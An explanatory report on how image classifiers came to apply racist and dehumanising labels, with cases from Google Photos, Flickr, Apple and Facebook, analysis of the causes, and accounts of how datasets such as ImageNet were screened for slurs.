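# Offensive labels in image classifiers: how they arise and how developers screen for them

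## What counts as an offensive label, and the cases that made the problem known

An image classifier is a program that assigns one or more labels to an image, each with a score. Photo apps use classifiers to make a library searchable, so that typing "beach" finds pictures of beaches. Security cameras and cars use them too, and companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell them as a service that other developers build into their products. Most of the labels are unremarkable and correct, but since 2015 users and journalists have repeatedly found these systems applying insulting labels to people. In most of the cases described below, the people were Black.

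In the best-known case, in June 2015, Google Photos grouped pictures of a Black software developer and a friend under the label "gorillas". Google apologised and then stopped the app from returning that label. Offensive labels arise in more than one way, and what a developer has to check depends on the cause.

### What a classifier returns

Developers start with a label set, which lists the only labels the classifier can return. They then train a neural network, a program with many adjustable values, by running it on labeled images and changing the values until its output matches the labels.

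Label sets vary a good deal. In *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, Barlas, Krahn and colleagues ran 597 studio portraits through five commercial services in August 2021. Amazon's service returned 46 different labels, and the service from Clarifai, a smaller company, returned 77. The full label sets are larger, since studio portraits show only some of the things these services can label.

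The network computes a raw number for each label. In one common design, the softmax formula turns these numbers into shares that add up to one. If z is the raw number for a label, its share is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all the labels. Given a photograph of a teapot, a toy classifier with only four labels might compute raw numbers of 2 for "sofa", 1 for "dog", 0 for "bicycle" and −1 for "skyscraper". Softmax then gives "sofa" 64%, "dog" 24%, "bicycle" 9% and "skyscraper" 3%. All four labels are wrong, but the shares have to add up to one, so some label still comes out on top. This is called forced choice, meaning that the classifier must pick from its label set even when no label fits.

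The 64% is a confidence score. It measures only how "sofa" scored against three other labels, so it is a poor estimate of the probability that the label is correct, which is how people often read such numbers. Other classifiers score each label separately between zero and one, so a picture can have several high scores or none. That suits photo tagging, where several labels may be true at once. For instance, the photo-sharing site Flickr tagged a black-and-white picture of London's Tower Bridge "architecture", "outdoor", "city", "monochrome" and "skyline", CNNMoney (2015) reported.

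Developers still have to decide which labels the user sees. They can set a threshold, a score below which the product does not show a label. They can also show the top-5, the five labels with the highest scores for the image. Without a threshold, a top-5 list always has five entries, so it can include labels with very low scores. A threshold removes these weak guesses, along with some correct labels with low scores, but it does not remove a wrong label with a high score.

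### Three kinds of error

In this report, a slur label is a label that would be insulting on any image. A classifier that can return one has a faulty label set, because a slur label is never correct for any photograph. For example, such a classifier might label a selfie with a racial slur. ImageNet, a research collection of labelled photographs used to train many classifiers, included racial and sexual slurs because it took its labels from a dictionary database that contained them.

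The label "gorilla" is correct on a photograph of a gorilla, and a family back from the zoo may well search for it. On a photograph of a person, it is a dehumanising mislabel, meaning a label that is harmless on its proper object but degrading on a human being. The same is true of "ape", "animal" and "dog".

A label can also be offensive because of the place in the photograph. In May 2015, Flickr's software tagged a photograph of the gate at Dachau, the Nazi concentration camp, as "jungle gym". The same tag on another iron gate would be a harmless mistake. It is offensive here because of what happened at Dachau, and a classifier that has learned shapes and textures has no information about that history.

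A careful reviewer of a label set will catch the slurs but will rightly keep "gorilla" and "jungle gym", which are ordinary words that users want. Screening predictions is therefore a separate job from screening words. A list of a thousand labels takes perhaps a day or two to read, but screening predictions means judging each label together with the image it is applied to, and new images keep arriving for as long as people use the product. A developer who reports only that the label list is clean has given no evidence about dehumanising mislabels.

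### The cases from 2015 to 2025

Flickr, then owned by Yahoo, switched on automatic tagging in early May 2015. Within about two weeks, users had found the tags "ape" and "animal" on photographer Corey Deshon's portrait of a Black man named William. The same two tags also appeared on a picture of a white woman. CNNMoney described concentration camp photographs, besides the one of the Dachau gate, with the tag "sport". Griffin (2015), in *Flickr’s auto-tagging feature goes awry, accidentally tags black people as apes*, noted that most of the tags were correct and that the usual mistakes were understandable, such as tagging a motorbike as a bicycle.

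The white woman was wearing face paint, and CNNMoney took her picture as a sign that the software was not taking skin colour into account. Two photographs cannot show that, because the face paint may have led to the same wrong tag for a different reason. Testing the claim would require knowing how often each group of people gets the label. Flickr told users that deleting a wrong tag would teach the software to do better. Privacy International's *Image recognition software fails at automated tagging* reports that Flickr also removed some of the tags from the software's vocabulary. By 21 May, Flickr had corrected the tags on the two portraits but not the errors on the camp photographs.

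Google released its Photos app the same month. On Sunday 28 June Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer in New York, was scrolling through his pictures when he noticed that the app had begun to sort them by content. It had recognised his brother's graduation, but it had put a series of pictures of Alciné and a friend at a concert under "gorillas", as he told the radio station WNYC for *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015). The other groups in his screenshot, for airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and cars, were correct, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. The classifier worked well on the whole and still made this error, so good overall accuracy does not rule out offensive labels.

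Alciné wrote to Google on Twitter, and WNYC reported that the company resolved the matter within 14 hours. A spokeswoman said Google was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. Yonatan Zunger, the Google executive who answered Alciné, called the mistake "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen". He said the longer-term repair would involve working out which words need care in photos of people and improving image recognition itself, for example on dark-skinned faces. These are roughly the two jobs set out above. Alciné wanted to know what images Google had trained the system on to get such a result.

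Some years later, Google had a similar problem with its Nest home-security camera, which used a classifier to decide whether a person on the property was familiar. The camera mistook some Black people for animals, and Google fixed the problem before the product reached customers, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). The account relies on one unnamed former employee and does not give a date or the number of errors. If the account is accurate, this is the only case here in which internal testing found the problem before the public did.

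In April 2020, Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a reporter at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems, showed that Google's Vision service had labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned person's hand "gun" (Kayser-Bril, 2020, *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises*). When AlgorithmWatch put a light overlay on the hand, the label changed to "tool". Google apologised and raised the score required for the service to show "gun". The word is ordinary, but here it is insulting because it suggests that a Black person holding something is armed.

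Another test began with a complaint from Roy A., a Berlin lawyer whose iPhone 8 had put pictures depicting Black people under "Tier", the German word for "animal". In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril compared a picture of dark-skinned characters with a slightly modified version in which the skin was lighter. Apple's software labelled both versions "People", but it also labelled the darker one "Animals". Google Vision returned "Mammals" only for the darker version. Kayser-Bril then tried other cartoon characters in Google Vision, and in most cases adding a dark overlay to the skin produced an animal label. Google called the result unacceptable, and Apple did not respond.

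This is better evidence that skin tone drives the error than anything in the Flickr or Google Photos reports, because the two versions of a picture differed in little besides skin tone. But the pictures were drawings, and software may classify a drawing under a flat dark overlay differently from a photograph of a dark-skinned person. Kayser-Bril also did not say how many pictures he tried. A white colleague at AlgorithmWatch reported that Apple's software had labelled her children "Animal", so dark-skinned people were not the only ones given that label.

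Facebook's case involved a video that the Daily Mail had posted in June 2020, in which a white man appears to call the police on a group of Black men celebrating a birthday. At least one viewer saw the prompt "Keep seeing videos about Primates?" under it. Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, published a screenshot on 2 September 2021, and Facebook apologised the next day, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). The company told the BBC that the prompt was "an algorithmic error" and that it had disabled the whole topic-recommendation feature while it looked for the cause (*Facebook apology as AI labels black men 'primates'*). That explanation does not establish whether the software relied on the footage, the text around it or something else. The prompt was a recommendation rather than a photo label, but the result was similar,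 since software assigned an animal topic to a video of Black men.

The problem persisted after a decade of fixes, as a case from April 2025 shows. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), photographer William Damien describes searching his iPhone for "dog" and finding a portrait of his late grandmother Anna, a Ghanaian woman who had lived past a hundred, among the results. Damien had edited the black-and-white portrait to set her dark skin against a white shirt, and he thinks this caused the error. He notes that Anna appears many times in his library and that this happened with only one picture. He found no way to tell the phone that the result was wrong, so the portrait will keep appearing under "dog" unless he deletes it. When The New York Times tested Apple Photos in 2023, searches for monkeys and apes appeared to be disabled, but a block of that kind would not have covered "dog".

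Apart from AlgorithmWatch's comparisons, these are reports of individual errors that someone happened to notice, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. They do show that such errors reach the public even from large companies with strong reasons to avoid them. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who worked with the Photos team at Google after 2015, told The New York Times that with billions of users, even a one-in-a-billion glitch will surface.

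### Why the same mistake weighs differently on different people

Classifiers mislabel white people too. Zunger said in 2015 that Google had earlier had trouble with its software tagging people of all races as dogs, and Flickr tagged a white woman as an "ape." But how much an error hurts depends on what the label means to the person who gets it. Outrage is warranted when software labels a Black person an "ape" because the label repeats an old and deliberate insult.

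Racist scholars of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, among them Christoph Meiners and Louis Agassiz, claimed that non-white peoples had a separate origin, which in effect made them another species. Kayser-Bril, who traces this history, adds that racists generally agreed that these peoples were closer to animals than white people were. Exhibitors in Europe displayed non-white people behind fences or next to animals, most recently in France in 1994. Alciné, who knew this history, told WNYC that "gorilla" is "a term that's been used historically to describe black people in general", and he connected it with slavery and the cattle trade.

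Kayser-Bril concludes that an animal label on a Black character is not a bug that anyone can "fix", because it continues two centuries of institutional racism. This seems right as an explanation of why the label hurts, but his test is not enough to support it as a claim about engineering, and he concedes that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit. Even when a classifier outputs "ape" only because of poor training data, the label still insults the person in the photograph.

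Social psychologists call it dehumanisation when someone denies that a person is human or has human qualities, and blatant dehumanisation when the denial is explicit. Researchers on algorithms use a wider term, representational harm, for harm done by how a system portrays a group. Harm done by what a system gives or denies people is usually called allocative harm, as when a bank's software refuses loans to Black applicants. Representational harm includes demeaning a group, as the label "gorilla" does, stereotyping it, as "gun" does, and failing to recognise people at all. One error can do both kinds of harm. For example, a door camera that mistakes a visitor for an animal demeans the visitor and may also fail to tell anyone that a person is at the door.

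A developer who counts every wrong label as one error will therefore miss most of what matters here, because labeling a Black man "gorilla" counts the same as labeling a dog "horse."

Failure to recognise people is hard to screen for because there is no offensive word to find. In *Person, Human, Neither*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues looked for this failure in six commercial services, using what appear to be results from October 2018. Each service labelled the same 597 portraits of people in grey T-shirts with neutral expressions. Amazon's service labelled every portrait "person" and "human". Google's gave 492 portraits no label that marked the sitter as human, although it returned "face" for 482 of those. Clarifai's returned "no person" for two portraits, both of Black people.

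The researchers report that error rates were highest for portraits of Black women. Their counts support this for Imagga, another tagging service, which omitted human labels for 5 of 104 Black women and 1 of 90 white women, though these numbers are small. The counts do not support it for Google, which omitted human labels for a smaller share of Black women (91 of 104) than of white women (86 of 90) or Latina women (all 56). Google's clear gap was between the sexes, with human labels missing for about 94% of the women and 70% of the men. When members of the same team ran the portraits again in August 2021, Google's service no longer returned "person" for any of them. Its new labels included "human body" and "mammal".

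## Tracing the cause, and what retraining can repair

If a classifier labels a portrait "mammal" or "gorilla", retraining it on more pictures of people may help, depending on the cause. Developers usually think of this fix first. Five causes are worth checking for, and several can contribute to the same error.

### No correct label to choose

Sometimes the label set contains no suitable label for an image. Much research on image classifiers uses a 1,000-label version of ImageNet. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that only three of those labels are for people: "scuba diver", "bridegroom" and "baseball player". If a classifier must choose one of the 1,000 labels for a photo of a woman at a desk, it will name her clothing, something on the desk or something that isn't there.

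Such a guess can look confident after softmax converts each label's raw number, z, into a share: e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all labels. Suppose a toy classifier has only the labels "gorilla", "teddy bear" and "bicycle", and computes raw numbers of 2, 1 and −1 for a photograph of a woman. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, so "gorilla" gets 71%. If the developer adds the label "person" and the retrained classifier gives it a raw number of 5, with the others unchanged, "person" gets 93% and "gorilla" drops to 5%.

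Adding the label "person" helps only if the classifier can recognise the person. If it gives "person" a score of only 1.5, "gorilla" is still more probable, at 49% to 30%.

To check for forced choice, a developer can look through the label set for words that would be correct on an ordinary portrait, then run the classifier on portraits of many kinds of people. If forced choice is the only cause, people of every group will get wrong labels, mostly the names of clothes and objects. The raw numbers can also help, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Raw numbers of −8, −9 and −11 give the top label the same 71% share as 2, 1 and −1, so a label can get a high share even when every label fits badly.

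Developers can repair a classifier that has no labels for people by adding such labels and retraining it, or by letting it return no label. Adding portraits without adding a label does nothing, because there is still no correct answer to train towards. Importing ImageNet's full list of 2,832 categories of people isn't safe either, because that list included the slurs.

### Too few dark-skinned people in the training images

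A classifier with a "person" label can still fail on groups of people who rarely appear in its training images. Yang and colleagues note that accuracy depends heavily on the number of training examples, and that a model trained to get most cases right tends to do worse on unusual ones. They also cite earlier work showing that most pictures in the 1,000-label ImageNet come from Europe and the United States, and that models trained on it are less accurate on pictures from elsewhere.

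If dark-skinned people are scarce in the training data, the classifier should make more errors on them across many labels. It should more often fail to label them "person", "bride" or "doctor", as well as confuse them with animals. The error rate should fall as the developer adds photographs of them. If the classifier gives one group a single odd label but otherwise performs about equally across groups, the problem probably has another cause.

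Counting the training images is a sensible first step, but the count can mislead. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. White people made up about 28% of the people they detected, roughly four times the share of Black people, and the race was unclear in more than half of the detections. But the collection shows about 200 million people, so a quarter of the white share is still about 14 million pictures of Black people. A model trained on the whole collection may still do worse on Black people, but a shortage of pictures is a weak explanation.

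Collecting more pictures can create problems of its own. In 2019 Google tried to improve face recognition on Android phones by adding face scans of people with dark skin to its data. Its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students for the scans, a practice Google executives called "very disturbing", according to The New York Times.

### Accidental correlations

A classifier can also learn to use a person's skin color as a clue to something else in the picture. Stock and Cisse, of Facebook's AI research group, looked for this in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), using the ImageNet label "basketball". The training pictures for that label were about balanced by race, with at least one white person in 55% of them and at least one Black person in 53%.

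They then looked for the pictures that the model treated as typical. They altered each picture in tiny steps, each chosen to push the model towards a wrong label. If the model still predicted "basketball" after ten steps, they called the picture a prototype. If a single step changed the prediction, they called it a criticism, meaning a picture that poorly fits what the model learned about the label. About 78% of the prototypes showed a Black person and 44% a white person. Among the criticisms, 90% showed a white person and about 20% a Black person.

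Stock and Cisse also collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which the main visible difference was skin colour. The model labelled every picture of a Black person "basketball" and gave the others different labels. They report that the model also very often labelled Asian people dressed in red "ping-pong ball".

The researchers call the reason unclear, but they suggest that Black people were more common under "basketball" than under the other labels. Suppose, as an illustration, that Black people appear in 3% of the pictures under all other labels, and white people in 30%. A Black person would then be about 18 times as common in basketball pictures as elsewhere, and a white person less than twice as common. Dark skin would therefore be useful evidence for "basketball", even though the basketball pictures are balanced. ImageNet's collection method can easily produce such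 imbalances, because the workers who checked the pictures accepted any image that contained the target object, whoever else was in it.

Some of the evidence is thin. Stock and Cisse do not say how many web pairs they used, and two photographs from the internet never differ in skin colour alone. They say that skin colour was among the most important regions in one basketball picture, but the picture's caption mentions only the writing on the jersey and then the ball. The prototype figures are stronger evidence, though they cover only one label. The correlation persists in LAION-400M, where Girrbach and colleagues found basketball among the topics most closely linked to Black men.

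Matched pairs of images are the best way to recognise this cause. In AlgorithmWatch's test, a light overlay on a hand changed the label from "gun" to "tool". Developers can repair the classifier by adding training pictures that break the link between skin colour and label, such as pictures of Black people cooking, reading and repairing bicycles, labelled with those activities. Balancing the pictures for one label at a time will not break that link.

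### Associations learned from captions

Some newer systems have no fixed label set. One is CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI published in 2021 and trained on images together with their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training adjusts both networks so that an image and its caption get similar lists. A user can then supply any labels, and the model picks the one whose list is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification.

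If captions on the web often mention crime next to pictures of a certain group, a classifier trained on those captions may associate the word "criminal" with pictures of that group, even though nobody decided that it should.

Girrbach and colleagues measured how often this happens in LAION-400M. They ran a person detector over the collection and dropped people who were too small to make out. They then had three vision-language models label samples for perceived gender and race, trained classifiers almost entirely on the cases where all three agreed, and used those classifiers to label the rest. In a check of 648 images, the race classifier agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, which was only moderately well.

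The researchers then selected every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those images with the people in the whole collection. Men were over-represented by 57%, Black people by 51%, and people who looked Middle Eastern by 206%, or about three times their expected share. White and East Asian people were both under-represented by 22%. The people pictured had not necessarily committed crimes, since the captions could also be about victims, judges or police officers, but this may make little difference to a model that learns from captions.

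Models largely pick up the gender associations in their training captions. For more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", Girrbach and colleagues calculated how often each word appeared with pictures of women rather than men. They then measured how much closer a CLIP model trained on the same data placed the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A straight line fitted to these two measures accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on the test pictures used. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, the figure was about 64%. The researchers summarise this as 60–70% of gender bias, though strictly it is a share of the variation between words.

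The result for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who were not white. So the study shows that crime captions over-represent Black and Middle Eastern people, and that gender associations in captions mostly carry over to models. It is reasonable to guess that racial associations do too, but the study has not shown this. It also provides little evidence about "gorilla", since the count covered crime words.

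A developer can suspect captions when the offensive labels describe character or conduct, like "thief", and when the groups that the classifier labels this way more often are also described this way more often in the training text. The remedies are to filter the captions or rebalance the data.

### A loss that treats all mistakes alike

Training adjusts a classifier's network to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The usual loss for a softmax classifier is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct label. If a photograph of a woman gets 60% for "person", the loss is 0.51 whether the other 40% goes to "statue" or to "gorilla", so training does no more to avoid the offensive mistake than to avoid the harmless one.

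The same loss also penalises answers that most people would accept. Stock and Cisse showed workers the pictures that ImageNet models had got wrong, along with the models' answers. When they counted an answer as correct if at least four of five workers accepted it, one model's error rate fell from 22.69% to 9.47%. Many of the "mistakes" were answers like "wing" for a picture filed under "airliner". A standard loss treats such an answer as no better than labelling a person "gorilla".

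A developer can change this by adding a penalty for particular mistakes. If the penalty is five times the share given to "gorilla" on any picture of a person, the loss in the example rises from 0.51 to 2.51, while the loss in the "statue" case stays at 0.51. Someone has to list the mistakes to penalize, because a photograph contains no information about the history of racist insults. The penalty will probably also reduce accuracy somewhat on real gorillas.

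It is unclear how much this achieves. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) discuss a related objection to giving some training examples more weight than others, that a network large enough to fit every example perfectly may turn out much the same whatever the weights. They expect weights to matter more for models that train on billions of web images and go through the data only a few times. A penalty has the same problem. If the share for "gorilla" is already close to zero on every training portrait, the penalty has almost nothing left to reduce, and the error can still appear on a new photograph.

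This cause leaves no particular trace in the output, so developers find it by reading the training code. Any classifier trained with the standard loss has it, so it is better to think of it as a missing safeguard than as an alternative to the other explanations.

### Two accounts of the Google Photos error

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that the 2015 error occurred because the training collection did not contain enough photos of Black people. They added that Google had missed the problem because it had not asked enough employees to try the feature before release. The testers' race also matters. According to USA Today's *Google Photos labeled black people 'gorillas'* (2015), African Americans made up just 2% of Google's workforce. If a company with that workforce picks 50 testers at random, there is about a 36% chance that none of them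 is Black.

Yonatan Zunger, the executive who answered Jacky Alciné on Twitter, had led the technical work on Google's social products, including photos. According to a later essay attributed to Zunger, the training data "included a wide range of people of all races and colors". By this account, the software sometimes confused people of any race with animals, and one of those mistakes happened to match an old racist slur.

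The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the training data had too few photographs of Black people, adding more should bring the error rate down to about the rate for white people, and until then the classifier should also do worse on Black people in other ways. If the data were already varied enough, adding photographs should change little. White people should also get animal labels at a similar rate, though with less insulting animals, and developers would have to fix the problem by handling the label "gorilla" specially.

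The 2015 evidence partly fits each account. On 30 June Zunger wrote that until recently the software had been "confusing white faces with dogs and seals", in a tweet reproduced by Colorlines (2015). That supports the second account, but nobody has published the error rates needed for the comparison. Zunger also spoke of the software failing to see faces in pictures at all, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Google apologises after photo app tags black couple as 'gorillas'*, and promised better recognition of dark-skinned faces. Those remarks sound more like the former employees' account.

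Neither account fits very well with Alciné's tweet, quoted by USA Today, that the app was mislabelling "only photos I have with her". If dark skin alone had caused the error, other pictures of Alciné should have been affected too. The lighting at the concert or the way the two friends were posing may have played a part, which would make this partly an accidental correlation, but one person's photo library isn't enough evidence to settle the question.

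Later events also reveal little about the cause. USA Today reports that Google's first fix did not work and that the company then dropped the label, but it does not describe that fix. A spokesman told The New York Times in 2023 that Google had since diversified its image datasets, yet the label was still blocked. Either the new data had not solved the problem or Google did not want to risk restoring the label to find out.

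The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A collection can include people of every race and still have too few of one, and "a wide range" doesn't specify proportions. Only Google could have settled the question, by retraining the 2015 system with different numbers of Black people in the data and counting the animal labels on new portraits of each group. Until someone runs that test, developers can't be sure that adding photographs would have been enough.

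### What balancing the data achieves

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the kind of experiment missing from the Google Photos case, though for gender and occupation rather than race. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-caption pairs. Some models got the original data. For others, the researchers dropped about 10% of the examples so that men and women appeared equally often and neither gender was associated with any listed occupation.

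Researchers measured two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general tendency to favor one group, such as scoring "man" above "woman" when nothing in the picture supports it. Association bias is a link between a group and a label, such as scoring "pilot" higher for men than for women. Offensive labels are mostly a form of association bias.

Balancing the training data reduced both representation bias and association bias. Representation bias depended mostly on the most recent training data, so balanced data in the final 10% of training had a large effect. Association bias fell gradually as the total amount of balanced training increased, whether that training came first or last. Developers who briefly retrain an existing model on balanced data should therefore expect less improvement in association bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend using balanced data from the start.

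Researchers also tried removing indirect links. A model may associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. So they broke the link between gender and a list of related things, such as computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias but made association bias worse, probably because the procedure could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

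Balancing reduced the bias modestly, but most of it remained. The researchers showed a later model, trained on 10 billion better-filtered examples, one man and one woman and had it choose which was, for example, the nurse. They recorded the largest gap between the sexes for any occupation. Balancing cut that gap from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of test pictures, from 38.2 to 33.7 on another and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third. Accuracy did not suffer, and on ImageNet it rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. In the earlier models, whose training data was filtered less carefully, balancing had worsened performance at matching pictures with captions because it removed pictures of people.

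The researchers conclude that balancing the data is useful but not enough alone, and the numbers support this. It is less clear whether balancing would help as much with race or with animal labels. In 2025, Girrbach and colleagues still listed race bias under rebalanced data as future work.

### Larger training sets and the label "criminal"

Developers often retrain on more data for reasons unrelated to offensive labels. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this also improves the labels, using 14 published versions of CLIP. Some had been trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B, a similar collection of 2 billion image-text pairs.

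Each model matched each of 597 studio portraits, which Barlas and colleagues also used, to one of eight phrases. One phrase was "a photo of a human being". The other seven named an animal, a gorilla, a chimpanzee, an orangutan, a thief, a criminal and a suspicious person, all labels that OpenAI had used in its own test of CLIP.

With the larger training set, the label "criminal" became less common in the smaller models, by an average of 33 percentage points, but more common in the largest model, by an average of 37.5 points. The table shows how often the largest model assigned "criminal" for each group, and how its use of two other labels changed, in percentage points.

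| Group | "Criminal", 400 million pairs | "Criminal", 2 billion pairs | Change in "suspicious person" | Change in "human being" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 12% | 77% | −65 | +1 |
| Latino men | 2% | 71% | −75 | +6 |
| White men | 8% | 61% | −52 | −2 |
| Asian men | 0% | 29% | −79 | +50 |
| Black women | 21% | 41% | −5 | −15 |
| Latina women | 4% | 39% | +5 | −41 |
| White women | 2% | 23% | +34 | −56 |
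| Asian women | 0% | 7% | −18 | +11 |

Birhane and colleagues emphasise that the "criminal" label increased by 65 percentage points for Black men and 69 for Latino men. The last two columns show that the model trained on less data had already labelled most of these men "suspicious person", and that training on more data mostly changed that label to "criminal". This is still worse, since "criminal" is the harsher word. The largest move away from "human being" was among white women. A developer who tracked only "criminal", or only Black men, would have misread the results.

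A smaller model showed the same pattern in reverse. With more data, its use of "criminal" for Black women fell by 69 points, but its use of "suspicious person" rose by 62, so the first figure alone overstates the improvement.

The study also reports that labels such as "gorilla" became less common with more data, but the breakdown by group gives this little support. Two of the three model designs show no change in any animal label. In the third, the labels declined by about one or two percentage points in three groups, each small enough that the decline amounts to a single portrait. Clear studio portraits may be too easy to classify for this error to occur often enough to measure.

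Two features of the design are reasons for caution. The model had to pick one of eight phrases, and seven were insulting. The calculation also multiplies each similarity by 100 before applying softmax, so a difference of 0.03 in similarity makes one label 20 times as likely as another. Small changes in the model can therefore change the label for most of a group. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings could have given other results, and say they kept to standard choices for this reason.

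Other differences also make it hard to be sure that size was responsible. The makers of the larger collection accepted looser matches between picture and caption, with a similarity cut-off of 0.28 instead of 0.30. The names of the published models suggest that those trained on the larger collection also processed more than twice as many examples in total. Birhane and colleagues concede that batch size and the number of passes through the data probably mattered.

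An earlier paper, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), reports that the average score for "human being" fell from 0.186 to 0.094 with the larger collection. Its figures for Black women labelled "criminal" match those in the table, so it appears to describe the same model and is not separate confirmation. Other studies offer some support. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that CLIP models trained on more data more closely matched the structure of human biases in judging people by their faces. Girrbach and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Al Sahili, Patras and Purver that also found more racial and gender skew with the larger LAION collection, and they take this as a sign that the composition of the data matters more than the amount.

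The evidence shows that more data does not reliably remove offensive labels, though it does not show that more data generally adds them. After any retraining, a developer needs to test every label again for every group.

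## Screening the label list before training or release

If a label list contains a slur, the developer has to delete it, ideally before anyone collects pictures for it, because retraining the classifier does not change the list. Screening the list is one of the simplest checks available, since it needs only the list and people to read it. ImageNet was almost ten years old before its creators screened its labels carefully.

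### How slurs get from a dictionary into a classifier

ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a dictionary database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building in 1985. WordNet sorts about 170,000 words into some 117,000 synsets, according to *Words, Spaces and Generative AI* (2026). A synset is a set of synonyms for one concept, such as "dogsled, dog sled, dog sleigh", with a short definition. ImageNet's builders wanted pictures for as many nouns as possible, so they took their list of nouns from WordNet. They ended up with 21,841 labels, 2,832 of them for kinds of people.

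Slurs belong in a dictionary because readers need to look them up. When developers copy those entries into an image collection as labels, they also need photographs for each one, so they end up attaching slurs to pictures of real people.

In 2009, ImageNet's builders removed every synset whose definition contained the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". Yang and colleagues, a group that includes some of those builders, later found that racial and sexual slurs had survived. The filter could catch only the entries that WordNet's editors had marked with one of those four words. It could not catch "traitor", for example, a damning label that WordNet defines neutrally as "someone who betrays his country by committing treason".

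Screening could also miss an insult listed as a synonym of a plainer phrase. *Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2019) describes a photograph of a woman in a bikini filed under a synset that lists a sexual slur next to "slovenly woman", and one of a child in sunglasses filed under "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person".

Researchers at MIT and New York University began building the 80 Million Tiny Images collection in 2006. They copied nouns from WordNet, searched the web for each one and shrank the results to 32-by-32-pixel thumbnails.

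### How the labels came to light

Kate Crawford, who studies the politics of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen drew public attention to ImageNet's labels in 2019 with a web app called ImageNet Roulette. The app found any faces in a user's photo and labeled each one using a classifier they had trained only on ImageNet's categories of people. Axios' *The world through AI's eye* (2019) reports that some users got "woman" or "person", one result was "microeconomist", and many users got racist labels.

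ImageNet Roulette fairly demonstrated what was in the label list, but it was poor evidence of how products behave. Its classifier could choose only from labels for people, and Crawford and Paglen say they deliberately let the offensive ones through. WIRED (2019) pointed out that most models in practical use were trained on the 1,000-label version of ImageNet, which has no slurs among its labels for people.

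The clean-up began before the app launched. Yang and colleagues date the start of their project to September 2018 and say they disabled downloads of the full ImageNet collection in January 2019, which is also when Crawford and Paglen say the pictures disappeared. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) gives a later date, saying that ImageNet's team took the "Person" category down a week after the app's launch.

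An outside audit led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) reported that its categories included slurs for ethnic groups. One racial slur had nearly 2,000 images, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and "child molester" was also a label. The creators apologised within days of the press coverage. In a letter quoted by Fox News, they blamed an automated procedure "that relied on nouns from WordNet". They withdrew the collection permanently and asked other researchers to delete their copies.

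The MIT dataset's creators said they would not repair it because it had so many images, all of them tiny, that inspecting them by hand might not be feasible, according to Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels*. That is a good reason not to check 79 million images, but the list of labels was short enough to check. Their letter says the dataset used 53,464 nouns, which one person could read in about 74 hours at five seconds each.

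Prabhu and Birhane call this kind of inheritance the "WordNet effect", and they also found it in ML-Images, a collection from the Chinese company Tencent. ML-Images still had at least 315 of the labels that Yang and colleagues had rejected, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy".

### The screening of ImageNet's labels for people

Yang and colleagues gave the 2,832 synsets for people to 12 graduate students in their department, who came from four countries. Each student read a list of synsets with definitions and marked each one 0 for offensive, 1 for sensitive or 2 for safe. Offensive labels included slurs and profanity. Sensitive labels were not insulting in themselves but could offend if misapplied. The examples in the instructions included "Russian", "Christian" and "Transgender", as well as words that nobody would want applied to them, such as "thief" and "underling".

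The researchers wanted no offensive labels on the safe list and accepted losing some harmless ones. They told the students to flag a label if they could think of any reason against it. Every row started at 0, so any label a student skipped counted as offensive. They also told the students to read the definitions, because a word like "lightweight" can mean a wrestler or a person of little significance.

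For the final count, the researchers combined the offensive and sensitive categories into one class, "unsafe". This class contained 1,593 synsets (56% of the total) and 600,040 images. They classed the other 1,239 synsets, with 577,244 images, as "temporarily" safe.

More than half of ImageNet's labels for people (1,593 of 2,832) appear in the paper's appendix under the heading "offensive synsets", but most of these are not slurs. According to the team's web post, 2,394 synsets were marked safe or sensitive, which leaves 438 offensive ones. The other 1,155 on the list, including "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" and "crossover voter", were marked only as sensitive.

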